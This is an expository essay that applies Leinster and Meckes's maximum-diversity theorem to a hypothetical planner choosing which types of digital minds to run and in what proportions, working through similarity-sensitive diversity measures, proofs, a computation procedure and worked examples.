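# Maximum-diversity theorems and what a diversity-maximizing planner would do with digital minds

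## What does it mean to maximize the diversity of digital minds?

A maximum-diversity theorem concerns the proportions that make a mixture as diverse as possible, given a fixed list of types and how similar each type is to every other. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, proved such a theorem about species in an ecosystem and pointed out that it holds for any collection of objects sorted into types. Minds that run on computers could be such a collection, and whoever creates them may one day have to decide which ones to run, and in what proportions.

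A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, that could have welfare (things could go well or badly for it) and that its maker could copy exactly. Shiller (2026) writes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that digital minds remain largely hypothetical for now. To count them, he uses his own working definition, which is based on outward signs: stable goals, a coherent personality, an ability to act in an open-ended environment, a capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these but not all. He projects that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but his 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude, so the figures support little more than the claim that there could be a great many.

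Nobody chooses the mix of human minds, since parents cannot order a second copy of a child, but people who create digital minds can choose the mix. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) argues that if people can emulate a human brain on a computer at all, they can probably make N copies of one emulation for much less than N emulations of different people, because the copies need only one brain scan and engineers have to speed up the software only once. A creator who thinks a copy is worth as much as a new mind therefore has a reason to fill the machines with copies. That would produce a monoculture, a population made almost wholly of copies of one type or a few. A creator who wants something else has to set the mix on purpose. The planner is the imagined person who controls which types run and in what proportions.

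### Types, instances and similarities

The planner first needs a list of types (or kinds) of minds. A type is a class of minds that the planner treats as one thing when measuring diversity, and an instance is one running copy of a type. The share of the i-th type on the list, written p_i, is the proportion of all instances that belong to it, so the shares add up to 1. With 600 instances of one type and 400 of another, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. With 6 million and 4 million, the shares would be the same, and so would the measured diversity, because the measure uses only proportions.

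Drawing up the list is hard because the unit can be chosen in different ways. Shiller observes that one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred different virtual friends, and he chooses to count the friends rather than the hardware. Caviola and Saad (2025) considered whether to include an assumption about how to tell one digital mind from another in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert forecasts. Leinster and Meckes leave the unit open, so their "species" may be a genus, a strain of virus or a type of soil.

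Accounting for similarity makes that decision matter somewhat less. The most common diversity indices treat distinct species as if they had nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold (2012) objected in *Measuring diversity* that such indices rate six species of barnacle as being as diverse as six dramatically different species. They added a similarity matrix Z, a table with a row and a column for each type. The entry Z_ij gives the similarity of type i to type j on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and each type has similarity 1 to itself. How a planner would get these numbers for minds is a separate problem, and for now we assume the planner has them.

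Take three types of mind. A is an artificial mind not modeled on any human. B and C are emulations of the same woman, made from brain scans taken a few years apart.

| Similarity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The numbers come from Leinster's lecture slides *Maximizing biological diversity*, in which A is an oak and B and C are pines. He did not recast the trees as minds or do the arithmetic below.

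### From ordinariness to diversity

Draw one instance at random from the whole population. Its expected similarity to type i is the ordinariness of type i, written (Zp)_i:

(Zp)_i = Z_i1 p_1 + Z_i2 p_2 + … + Z_in p_n

If A, B and C each make up one third of the population, A has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.47, while B and C each have an ordinariness of (0.2 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7. All three are equally common, but B and C are more ordinary because they closely resemble each other.

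The next step is to average the ordinariness over all instances, so that each type counts in proportion to its share. Here the average is (0.47 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 0.62. A high average means that most instances belong to a few similar types, so Leinster and Cobbold take the reciprocal to get the diversity of order 2: 1/0.62 = 1.61. The average ordinariness is also the expected similarity of two instances drawn at random (the same instance may come up twice). Ecologists have long used one minus this expected similarity, which is called Rao's quadratic entropy.

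If we ignore similarity, every entry of Z between distinct types is 0, so Z is the identity matrix I. Each type then has an ordinariness of 1/3, so the average is also 1/3 and the diversity is 3.

Both results are effective numbers, which means that a population split equally among n completely dissimilar types has a diversity of n. A diversity of 1.61 means that the three types above are about as diverse as 1.6 completely dissimilar types in equal shares. When similarities are between 0 and 1, diversity is always between 1 and the number of types.

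The similarity scale also reduces the error from dividing types badly. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three wholly dissimilar species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which have a diversity of order 2 of 2.17. A taxonomist then splits the largest species into two equal halves. If the taxonomist treats the halves as having nothing in common, diversity rises to 3.57. With a similarity of 0.9 between the halves, it rises only to 2.26, and with a similarity of 1 it stays at 2.17. A planner who cannot decide whether two versions of a mind are one type or two can therefore list them separately and give them a high similarity, with little effect on the measured diversity.

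### The order q

The arithmetic mean is only one way to average. Leinster and Cobbold allow a whole family of averages, indexed by a number q from 0 to infinity, the order: the higher it is, the less rare types count. Raise each type's ordinariness to the power q − 1, take the average weighted by shares, undo the power, and take the reciprocal. The result is the diversity of order q:

D = ( p_1 (Zp)_1^(q−1) + … + p_n (Zp)_n^(q−1) )^(1/(1−q))

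The sum runs only over types that are present, meaning those with a share above 0. At q = 2 the formula gives back one divided by the plain average. At q = 1 it breaks down, since the outer exponent would be 1/0, but it settles to a limit as q approaches 1:

D = 1 / ( (Zp)_1^p_1 × (Zp)_2^p_2 × … × (Zp)_n^p_n )

This is the reciprocal of the geometric mean. As q goes to infinity, the average approaches the maximum, and diversity approaches one divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary type present. For A, B and C in equal shares, the diversity is 1.64 at order 1, 1.61 at order 2 and 1/0.7 = 1.43 at order infinity.

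When Z is the identity matrix, the ordinariness of a type is its share, and the formula reduces to the Hill numbers, a family of indices that ecologists already used. The Hill number of order 0 is the number of types present, and at order 1 it is the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2 it is one divided by the chance that two random individuals belong to the same type, and at order infinity it is one divided by the largest share.

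The choice of q can decide which of two populations is the more diverse. Leinster and Meckes illustrate this with two bird communities, one with four species and a single dominant one, the other with three species in balance. Here is a version with invented shares of wholly dissimilar minds:

| Shares of the types | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
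| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who values every type, however few its instances, will favour the population with four types, while someone who cares about what most of the population is like will favour the population with three. The ranking reverses a little above q = 0.6.

Such reversals are common in real data. Between surveys of a Caribbean reef in 1996 and 2005, three coral species disappeared from the count, so diversity fell at order 0. At every order from 1 upward, it rose by the equivalent of two or three species, because the remaining species were more equal in abundance. Leinster and Cobbold also compared sea-floor animals at 16 sites off Norway and found that the ranking depends on q for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. They recommend plotting diversity against q and reading the whole curve, since any single index depends on a judgement about how much weight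 to give rare species, which its user may not have noticed.

### Earlier uses on AI systems

Searches of a large preprint archive found no paper that applies these measures to digital minds as such, though a book chapter or blog post may well have done so. A growing body of work applies them to AI models and, more often, to what the models produce.

In the nearest case, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) used the Hill number of order 1 as an "effective number of distinct AI models". They asked how many models should share a fixed stock of training data when all of them go on to train on their collective output. Over ten rounds of such training, four models did better on average than one, two or sixteen at predicting held-out text. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds. But every model had an equal share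 and the index ignored similarities between models, so it was simply the number of models. The study measured predictive performance and did not consider welfare.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the diversity of model outputs in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 language models for metaphors about time and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and no other comparison came close. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which could be mistaken for two groups of roughly equal size. An earlier paper had described two clusters. A planner who measured diversity at only one order could make the same mistake about a population of minds.

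Other work measures outputs too. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the Hill number of order 1 to the claims that language models make. Several papers use the Vendi Score, a different effective number computed from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to the skills that a learning agent acquires. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to ideas from groups of language models, and reports that in 87% of comparisons the score agreed with experts about which set was more diverse. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) estimates how many independent lines of reasoning a group of agents contributes, also from the similarity of their answers.

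*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses the Leinster–Cobbold measure itself, with places in generated images as the types. Taking similarity into account can lower diversity but never raises it, as the drop from 3 to 1.61 above illustrates, so the paper is wrong to state that the Hill number is always smaller than the similarity-sensitive one.

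A count of effective outputs is at best indirect evidence about the minds that produced them, because one mind can write both a river metaphor and a weaver metaphor, and two quite different minds can give the same answer.

### The planner's question

The planner chooses the shares, which are data when we measure diversity. The list of n types and their similarity matrix Z, with Z_ij = Z_ji, are given. The shares must be zero or more and add up to 1, so the planner may set some of them to 0. The problem is to find which shares give the highest diversity of order q, and how high that diversity is.

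Equal shares maximize diversity when the types have nothing in common, but not for A, B and C. If A has half the population and B and C have a quarter each, A has an ordinariness of 0.6 and B and C each have 0.575. The average falls to 0.5875, and diversity of order 2 rises from 1.61 to 1.70. Raising A's share to 0.6, with 0.2 each for B and C, lowers diversity to 1.64. The best mix at order 2 gives A close to half the population.

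The remaining parameter is q, which sets how much rare types matter. Leinster and Meckes proved that at least one mix maximizes diversity at every value of q, even though the ranking of two populations can flip as q changes. A planner can therefore choose the shares without first settling on a value of q.

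## Why does one mix of types maximize diversity at every order?

Leinster and Meckes proved that for any symmetric similarity matrix Z with no negative entries and a positive diagonal, at least one mix of types maximizes diversity at every order q from 0 to infinity. They also proved that the maximum is the same at every order. This value is the maximum diversity of Z, written D_max, and a mix that reaches it at every order is a maximizing mix.

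The result is surprising because changing q changes what we measure. If we ranked athletes by their times over 100 metres and then over a marathon, we would expect different winners. The ranking of mixes also changes with q, yet at least one mix stays first whatever q is. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, calls this the best of all possible worlds, if we see diversity as a good thing. Stefan Forcey also called the result surprising in his review of the book for the European Mathematical Society.

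A maximizing mix ranks first at every order q, but the ranking of the mixes below it still depends on q. A planner who cannot run a maximizing mix therefore has to consider q again.

### Why the orders agree

Diversity is one divided by an average of ordinariness, and the order q determines which average. For the numbers 1 and 3, weighted equally, the harmonic mean is 1.5, the geometric mean is 1.73, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the maximum is 3. These are the averages for orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity. They rise because a higher order gives more influence to the larger number. So as q rises, the average ordinariness of a population rises and its diversity falls.

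The only exception is a population in which all the types present are equally ordinary. If every type has an ordinariness of 0.5, then every kind of average is also 0.5, and the diversity is 2 at every order. A plot of diversity against q is then a horizontal line, so we can call such a mix flat (Leinster and Meckes say "invariant"). A flat mix need not be diverse, since a population with only one type is flat and has a diversity of 1.

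For any order q between 0 and 1, some mix has the highest diversity, because diversity changes continuously with the shares and the shares range over a closed, bounded set. Leinster and Meckes showed that this mix must be flat. To prove this, they considered how diversity changes when a small share moves from the most ordinary type present to the least ordinary one.

Write S for the sum inside the diversity formula:

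S = p_1 (Zp)_1^(q−1) + … + p_n (Zp)_n^(q−1)

Diversity is S raised to the power 1/(1−q). This power is positive when q is below 1, so diversity is highest when S is highest. Let j be the least ordinary type present and k the most ordinary. Adding a small amount t to the share of j has two effects on S:

- The new instances add t (Zp)_j^(q−1).
- Every type i becomes more ordinary by t Z_ij, because there are now more instances of j for it to resemble. Since the exponent q − 1 is negative, this lowers S, by about t (1−q) times the sum of p_i Z_ij (Zp)_i^(q−2) over the types present.

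We can bound the loss. No type present is less ordinary than j, and the exponent q − 2 is negative, so (Zp)_i^(q−2) is at most (Zp)_j^(q−2). If we replace the first with the second throughout and take it outside the sum, the sum becomes p_1 Z_1j + … + p_n Z_nj, which is the ordinariness of j because Z is symmetric. The loss is therefore at most t (1−q) (Zp)_j^(q−1), so the net gain is at least t q (Zp)_j^(q−1).

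The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed shows that taking t away from k costs at most t q (Zp)_k^(q−1). For small t, the whole transfer therefore raises S by at least

t q [ (Zp)_j^(q−1) − (Zp)_k^(q−1) ]

This is positive whenever j is less ordinary than k. But the mix already maximizes S, so no transfer can raise S. Therefore j and k are equally ordinary, and since they are the two extremes, every type in between is just as ordinary.

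The three minds from the previous section are an example of this. When all have equal shares, A, the artificial mind, is less ordinary than the emulations B and C. Moving 5% of the population from B to A raises the diversity of order 1/2 from 1.65 to 1.68.

A flat mix that maximizes diversity at one order also maximizes it at every higher order. As q rises, its diversity stays the same, while the diversity of any other mix stays the same or falls, so no other mix can become more diverse than it. For example, the flat mix that maximizes diversity at q = 1/100 does so at every order from 1/100 upward.

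That leaves order 0, where diversity can jump. If the types have nothing in common, adding one instance of a third type to a population of millions with two types raises the diversity of order 0 from 2 to 3. We therefore cannot assume in advance that some mix reaches the highest value.

Leinster and Meckes approach order 0 through a series of positive orders, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and take a flat best mix for each. Since the shares range over a closed, bounded set, we can pick out mixes from this series that approach a limiting mix. Any type present in the limit is also present in all the mixes near it. Since the types present in each of those mixes are equally ordinary, the types present in the limit are too, so the limiting mix is flat.

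The limiting mix is best at every order above 0. At q = 1/100, for instance, every mix far enough along the series is best, and diversity at that order changes continuously with the shares, so the limit is best too. The limiting mix is also best at order 0, because a mix's diversity at order 0 is the limit of its diversity as q falls to 0. If another mix were more diverse at order 0, it would also be more diverse at some small order above 0, and none is. Because the limiting mix is flat, the highest diversity is the same at every order.

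Leinster had already given a longer proof of the theorem in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009), which he described as preliminary. He worked at order 0 and used induction on the number of types. If the list of types splits into two groups with no similarity between them, the order-0 diversity of the whole is the sum of the groups' diversities, so he could combine a best mix for each. If the list does not split, he took a series of mixes whose diversity approaches the upper limit. Either the series leads to a flat mix with every type present, or he could remove a type without lowering the limit, leaving a shorter list that the induction covers.

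### One order is enough

Leinster and Meckes proved that any mix that maximizes diversity at one order above 0, including infinity, maximizes it at every order. So a planner who finds the mix with the highest diversity of order 2 has also found the best mix for every other order.

The mix has diversity D_max at order 2. Diversity never rises with q, so the mix's diversity at order 0 is at least D_max. It also cannot exceed D_max, so the mix has the same diversity at orders 0 and 2. Only a flat mix can have the same diversity at two different orders, so the mix is flat and has diversity D_max at every order.

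The planner can therefore work with whichever order is easiest. At order 2, the task is to minimize the expected similarity of two instances drawn at random. At order infinity, it is to minimize the ordinariness of the most ordinary type present. For types with nothing in common, that means making the largest share as small as possible, which equal shares do.

Order 0 is an exception. Suppose three types have nothing in common and their shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The diversity of order 0 is 3, the maximum, because all three types are present, but the diversity of order 2 is only 1.04. A planner who only wanted every type to exist could achieve this with a population made up almost entirely of one type.

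### How to find a maximizing mix

The proof shows that a maximizing mix exists, but not what it is. It also shows that every maximizing mix is flat, so the planner only has to find the flat mixes and pick the one with the highest diversity.

Suppose that a flat mix contains some of the types on the list and that each of them has ordinariness K. Divide every share by K. The results are numbers w_i such that, for each type present,

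Z_i1 w_1 + Z_i2 w_2 + … = 1

where the sum runs over the types present. Numbers that satisfy these equations are called a weighting, and their sum is the magnitude of the matrix. Since the shares add up to 1, the magnitude here is 1/K, which is the diversity of the mix. We can also go the other way. If we solve the equations and find that none of the numbers is negative, dividing them by their sum gives the shares of a flat mix.

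The simplest case is two types with similarity z < 1. The equations are w_1 + z w_2 = 1 and z w_1 + w_2 = 1, so w_1 and w_2 both equal 1/(1 + z) and the magnitude is 2/(1 + z). This exceeds 1, the diversity of either type alone, so equal shares are best. The maximum diversity is 2 when the types have nothing in common and falls toward 1 as they become more alike.

When the two types have a similarity of exactly 1, any two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are a weighting. Every mix of the two types then has a diversity of 1, so every mix maximizes diversity. The theorem guarantees at least one maximizing mix, but there can be many. If a symmetric matrix has several weightings, they all have the same sum, so the matrix has only one magnitude.

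Leinster and Meckes turn this into a procedure, which they call the computation theorem:

1. Go through every subset of the types on the list.
2. For each subset, keep only the rows and columns of Z that belong to it, and solve the equations for a weighting.
3. Discard the subset if every weighting contains a negative number, since shares cannot be negative, or if there is no weighting at all.
4. Find the largest magnitude among the remaining subsets. This is D_max, and dividing a weighting with no negative numbers by it gives a maximizing mix.

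Going through the subsets is necessary because a maximizing mix may give some types zero weight, meaning a share of exactly 0.

### A newt and two frogs

Leinster and Meckes apply the procedure to an imaginary pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog. If we ignored how much more the frogs resemble each other than the newt, we would give each species a third of the population. If we treated the frogs as the same species, we would give the newt half and each frog a quarter. The mix that maximizes diversity should be somewhere in between.

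In his book, Leinster sets the similarity between the frogs at 0.9 and the similarity between the newt and either frog at 0.4. The pond has seven non-empty subsets of species. By hand, the procedure gives:

| Subset | Weighting | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Any one species | 1 | 1 |
| The two frogs | 0.526 each | 1.053 |
| The newt and either frog | 0.714 each | 1.429 |
| All three species | newt 0.696, each frog 0.380 | 1.456 |

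No weighting contains a negative number, so we keep all seven subsets. The full set of three species has the largest magnitude, 1.456. Dividing its weighting by that magnitude gives the newt a share of 0.478 and each frog 0.261, as Leinster and Meckes report.

The next table compares this mix with three others.

| Shares (newt, frog, frog) | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.425 | 1.415 | 1.406 | 1.304 |
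| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 1.429 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.429 | 1.429 | 1.429 | 1.429 |
| 0.478, 0.261, 0.261 | 1.456 | 1.456 | 1.456 | 1.456 |

Equal shares give less diversity than the maximizing mix at every order, and the gap is widest at order infinity, where only the most ordinary species counts. Giving the newt half the population comes very close to the maximum. The mix with the newt and only one of the frogs is flat but less diverse than the maximizing mix, so the procedure has to compare magnitudes after finding the flat mixes.

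The same calculation for the three minds gives shares of 0.484 for A and 0.258 each for B and C, with a maximum diversity of 1.703. Both emulations stay in the population, but together they make up only slightly more of it than A does. Each of the three minds has an ordinariness of 0.587, so instances of A and B have the same expected similarity to a randomly drawn instance, even though B has a near-duplicate in the population and A does not.

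### How much work the search takes

A list of n types has 2^n subsets, so each new type doubles the work. Leinster and Meckes report that Cobbold ran the procedure on an ordinary laptop with unoptimized code. It took a few seconds for 25 types, which have about 34 million subsets. At the same speed per subset, 50 types would take years.

A cleverer method is unlikely to help in every case. Leinster and Meckes show this with matrices in which every similarity is either 0 or 1. For such a matrix, D_max is the size of the largest group of types in which no two are similar. If that group has m types, giving each of them a share of 1/m produces a diversity of m, so D_max is at least m.

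The other half uses order infinity. For any mix, we pick the largest group of mutually dissimilar types among those present. Every type present has similarity 1 to at least one member of this group, since otherwise we could add it to the group. Adding up the ordinariness of the members therefore counts every instance in the population at least once, so the total is at least 1. The group has at most m members, so at least one of them has an ordinariness of 1/m or more, and the diversity of order infinity is at most m. This holds for every mix, so by the main theorem no mix can have diversity above m at any order.

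Finding the largest group of this kind is equivalent to finding the largest clique in a network, a famous NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Many lists are much easier than this. Leinster and Meckes identify two kinds of matrix for which the planner can skip the subsets and solve the equations once, for the full list:

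- Similarities that come from a family tree, where two types are more alike the more recently their branches split.
- Similarities so low that, for each type, its similarities to all the other types add up to less than 1 (on a scale where each type has similarity 1 to itself).

The newt and the frogs fit the family-tree pattern, and so do A, B and C. In both examples, the full list gives the answer straight away.

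The planner can also find the best mix by minimizing the expected similarity of two random instances, which is a quadratic function of the shares. Leinster and Meckes do not spell out this shortcut, but it follows from their result that one order is enough. If Z has no negative eigenvalues, the function is convex, so any mix that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Standard software solves such problems for thousands of types. The hard cases are among the matrices with negative eigenvalues, where a search can get stuck at a mix that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

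### What happens when similarity has a direction

So far, type i has been as similar to type j as j is to i. Without this symmetry, the theorem fails. Leinster and Meckes give an example with two types, each with similarity 1 to itself. The similarity of type 1 to type 2 is 1/2, but the similarity of type 2 to type 1 is 0. The ordinariness of type 1 is then p_1 + p_2/2, and that of type 2 is p_2.

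| Order | Highest diversity | Shares of types 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, approached but never reached | close to 1 and close to 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| ∞ | 1.5 | 1/3, 2/3 |

(The paper misprints the best mix at order 2 as 1/2 and 0, which do not add up to 1. Leinster's book has the correct shares.)

At order 0, no mix of the two types maximizes diversity. Diversity of order 0 adds up each type's share divided by its ordinariness. For type 2 this ratio is p_2/p_2, which is 1 as long as any of type 2 remains. The rarer type 2 is, the closer type 1's ratio gets to 1, so the planner can always increase diversity slightly by making type 2 rarer. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the diversity is 1.995. But if type 2 disappears altogether, the diversity drops to 1.

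The mix with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 is flat, with a diversity of 1.5 at every order, but equal shares give a higher diversity at order 2. This could not happen with a symmetric matrix, where a mix that is best at order infinity is best at every order. The proof fails where we replaced p_1 Z_1j + … + p_n Z_nj by the ordinariness of j. Without symmetry, this sum, which measures how similar the population is to j, can differ from ordinariness, which measures how similar j is to the population.

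Some measures of similarity between minds would plausibly be asymmetric. Suppose we measure one mind's similarity to another by the fraction of the other's memories it has, and C comes from a scan taken ten years after the scan for B. C may have nearly all of B's memories, while B has none from the last ten years. Or suppose we measure how well one mind could do another's job. A mind with broad abilities might replace a specialist quite well, while the specialist could not replace it at all. Ecologists have the same problem with some measures based on evolutionary trees, because time on the tree runs only one way. The theorem fails in such cases, which Leinster calls an important restriction.

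A planner with directional similarities could choose a value of q and defend the choice, or make the matrix symmetric by averaging the two directions. Leinster and Meckes do not propose averaging, but the formula for order 2 gives some support for it. The expected similarity of two random instances gives equal weight to the similarity of i to j and that of j to i, so averaging them leaves the diversity of order 2 unchanged for every mix. In the example, both similarities become 1/4, equal shares are best at every order, and the maximum diversity is 1.6.

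However, averaging changes the diversity at other orders and discards the direction of similarity. If the planner cares about similarity because one mind can replace another, the average doesn't show which of the two is replaceable.

### Lists with infinitely many types

A planner might be able to vary a mind continuously, for example by adjusting how willing it is to take risks. There would then be infinitely many types, too many to list with their shares. Leinster and Roff (2019), in *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, extended the theorem to this case. They replace the list of types with a compact space, such as any closed, bounded range of settings, the matrix with a continuous similarity function, and the shares with a probability distribution over the space.

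If similarity is symmetric, one distribution again maximizes diversity at every order, and the maximum is the same at every order. The proof follows the same plan, but the analysis is harder. Leinster and Roff usually define similarity as e^(−d), where d is the distance between two points, so points at distance 0 have similarity 1 and distant points have similarity close to 0.

Meckes had used the maximum diversity of order 2 to study the dimension of geometric spaces before anyone knew whether another order would give a different number. The result shows that every order gives the same number. *Metric complexity is a Bryant–Tupper diversity* (2025) studies maximum diversity as a measure of the size of a space and cites Leinster and Meckes for this result.

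One adjustable trait is enough to show how the continuous case works. Suppose its settings run along a line from 0 to 2, so that the two extreme minds have a similarity of e^(−2), or about 0.14. Leinster's book gives the weighting for a line of any length, and the maximizing mix follows from it. A quarter of the population is at each extreme, and the other half is spread evenly in between. The extremes get extra weight because a mind at the end of the line has neighbours on only one side. Every setting then has an ordinariness of 1/2, so the maximum diversity is 2.

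A planner who ran only the two extremes, in equal shares, would have a diversity of 1.76. Adding one type at the midpoint, and choosing the best shares for the three types, would raise it to 1.92. All the other settings together would add only 0.08 more.

The answer depends on the unit of distance. If we multiply all the distances by 10, the line has length 20, the maximum diversity is 11, and each extreme gets only 4.5% of the population. Stretching the line further brings the maximizing mix closer to an even spread, and Leinster and Roff use this limit to define "uniform" on spaces where its meaning is not obvious. Two planners could therefore agree completely on which minds are more alike than others and still choose different mixes, because one of them thinks all the differences are larger.

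## Which kinds of mind would be left out, and which near-duplicates kept?

A diversity-maximizing mix can leave out a type of mind by giving it zero weight. Near-duplicates usually stay and divide a share between them, even though a second version of a mind adds little that is new. The type that drops out is one that resembles the population as a whole, though it may not closely resemble any single member.

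Leinster and Meckes concede that giving a species zero weight may sound shocking to an ecologist, and they defend it with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh pine species arrives at the same abundance as the others, pine dominates the forest even more, so diversity should fall. Removing that species should therefore raise diversity.

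The argument that adding a near-duplicate can lower diversity works when all shares are equal. Suppose that any two pines have a similarity of 0.9 and that the oak has a similarity of 0.2 to each pine, as with the emulations B and C and the artificial mind A. With equal shares, adding the eleventh pine lowers the diversity of order 2 from 1.260 to 1.248. But if the planner chooses the best shares in each case, adding it raises diversity very slightly, from 1.7356 to 1.7364. With these similarities, the best mix keeps all eleven pines, giving each 4.8% of the forest and the oak 47%.

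### Copies and near-copies

If two types have a similarity of exactly 1 to each other and the same similarities to everything else, the planner can split their joint share between them in any way. Suppose C were an exact copy of B. The best mix would give half the population to A and half to B and C together. Diversity would be the same whether B and C had a quarter each or B had the whole half, so maximizing it gives no reason to keep C or to leave it out.

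This freedom disappears as soon as the similarity falls below 1. Two types on their own get half each, even at a similarity of 0.999. When A is also in the population, B and C get 25.8% each at a similarity of 0.9, and their shares fall only towards 25% each as the similarity approaches 1.

A near-duplicate gets a smaller share of the population. If the planner lists A and a thousand versions of the same woman, all with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to A, then A gets 46.7% of the population and each version gets about 0.05%. Together the versions get 53.3%, barely more than the eleven pines had.

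### The rule for leaving a type out

In a maximizing mix, every type present has the same ordinariness, 1/D_max. A type that the mix leaves out also has an ordinariness, namely its expected similarity to an instance drawn at random from the population, even though no instance of it exists. The rule is that this number can't be lower than 1/D_max:

(Zp)_i ≥ 1/D_max for every type i with p_i = 0

This rule follows from a result of Leinster and Meckes, although they do not state the rule itself. They show that a maximizing mix also maximizes diversity of order 2. It therefore minimizes the expected similarity of two random instances, and that minimum is 1/D_max.

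Replace a small fraction t of the population, picked at random, with instances of the missing type i. Now draw two instances. Both belong to the old population with probability (1 − t)², one is old and one new with probability 2t(1 − t), and both are new with probability t². The expected similarity is therefore

(1 − t)²/D_max + 2t(1 − t)(Zp)_i + t² Z_ii

For small t, this differs from the old value by about 2t[(Zp)_i − 1/D_max]. If type i were less ordinary than the types present, the difference would be negative, so adding a few instances of i would raise diversity. But the mix already has maximum diversity, so i must be at least as ordinary as every type in it.

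The eleventh pine passes this test for admission. In the best mix of the oak and ten pines, each type present has an ordinariness of 0.576, while the eleventh pine has an ordinariness of 0.571. It is slightly less ordinary than the other pines because each of them is perfectly similar to its own instances, and the eleventh pine has no instances yet. A type not yet in the mix always has this small advantage over the type it resembles, and it is left out only if it resembles the rest of the population enough to cancel the advantage.

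Every maximizing mix includes any mind that has nothing in common with the others, because its ordinariness is 0 before it is added. More generally, a type is left out only if at least one of the types kept has a similarity of 1/D_max or more to it. Otherwise, its average similarity to the mix would be too low for it to be left out.

The rule also gives a sufficient condition for keeping a type, which the planner can check one type at a time. On a scale where each type has similarity 1 to itself, if the similarities of type i to all the other types add up to less than 1, every maximizing mix keeps i. Suppose a maximizing mix left i out, and let k be the type with the largest share. The ordinariness of i is a sum of terms Z_ij p_j over the other types. No p_j is larger than p_k, and the similarities add up to less than 1, so the sum is less than p_k. But k has an ordinariness of at least p_k,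 because its similarity to itself is 1. So i would be less ordinary than k, which contradicts the rule.

Leinster and Meckes prove the version for a whole list, by a different route that uses eigenvalues. They call a matrix strictly diagonally dominant if

Z_ii > sum of Z_ij over all j other than i, for every i

and show that when each Z_ii is 1, such a matrix has exactly one maximizing mix, which keeps every type.

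Every maximizing mix obeys the rule, but so do some worse mixes. Leinster and Meckes give an example with three types in a row. The middle type has similarity 1 to both ends, and the ends have similarity 0 to each other. The middle type might be a mind that can stand in for either of two others, which cannot stand in for each other at all. The only maximizing mix is (1/2, 0, 1/2), with a diversity of 2, and in it the middle type has an ordinariness of 1, above the ends' 1/2. But a population made up only of the middle type also obeys the rule, because all three types then have an ordinariness of 1, and its diversity is only 1. A planner can rely on the rule to identify a best mix if the mix is flat and Z has no negative eigenvalues, but in this example Z has one.

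### Three specialists and a generalist

Similarities of exactly 0 and 1 are extreme, so this invented example uses values in between. Three minds are specialists, one in mathematics, one in composing music and one in negotiation. A fourth mind, the generalist, does a bit of each. The generalist has similarity s to every specialist, and any two specialists have similarity s². Specialists are less similar to each other than to the generalist because they resemble each other only through what each shares with it.

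First leave the generalist out and give each specialist a third of the population. A specialist then has an ordinariness of (1 + 2s²)/3, while the generalist's is s. If s is the smaller number, adding the generalist raises diversity. If s is at least as large, the generalist gets zero weight. (The matrix has only positive eigenvalues, so the rule settles the matter in this case.)

| s | Similarity of two specialists | Ordinariness of a specialist, without the generalist | Ordinariness of the generalist | Generalist's best share | D_max |
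|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.360 | 0.2 | 16.7% | 3.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.440 | 0.4 | 6.25% | 2.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.573 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.744 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.873 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.145 |

At s = 0.6, no two of these minds are near-duplicates, but the best mix still leaves out the generalist, which sits in the middle. Four equal shares would give a diversity of 1.639 at order 2, compared with 1.744 without the generalist. At s = 0.9, all four are fairly close to being near-duplicates of each other, and the best mix again leaves out only the generalist.

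The generalist's position gets worse as the number of specialists grows. With n specialists in equal shares, each specialist has an ordinariness of (1 + (n − 1)s²)/n, and the generalist's is still s. The generalist gets zero weight when

(n − 1)s² − ns + 1 ≤ 0

The left side factors into ((n − 1)s − 1)(s − 1). Since s is below 1, the second factor is negative, so the condition holds once s reaches 1/(n − 1). With two specialists, this would require s = 1, so the generalist always stays. The threshold is 1/2 for three specialists and 1/9, or about 0.11, for ten. So with ten specialists and s = 0.2, the planner would leave out the generalist even though no two minds on the list have a similarity above 0.2. The generalist is the most ordinary mind on the list because it slightly resembles every specialist, while the specialists resemble each other even less.

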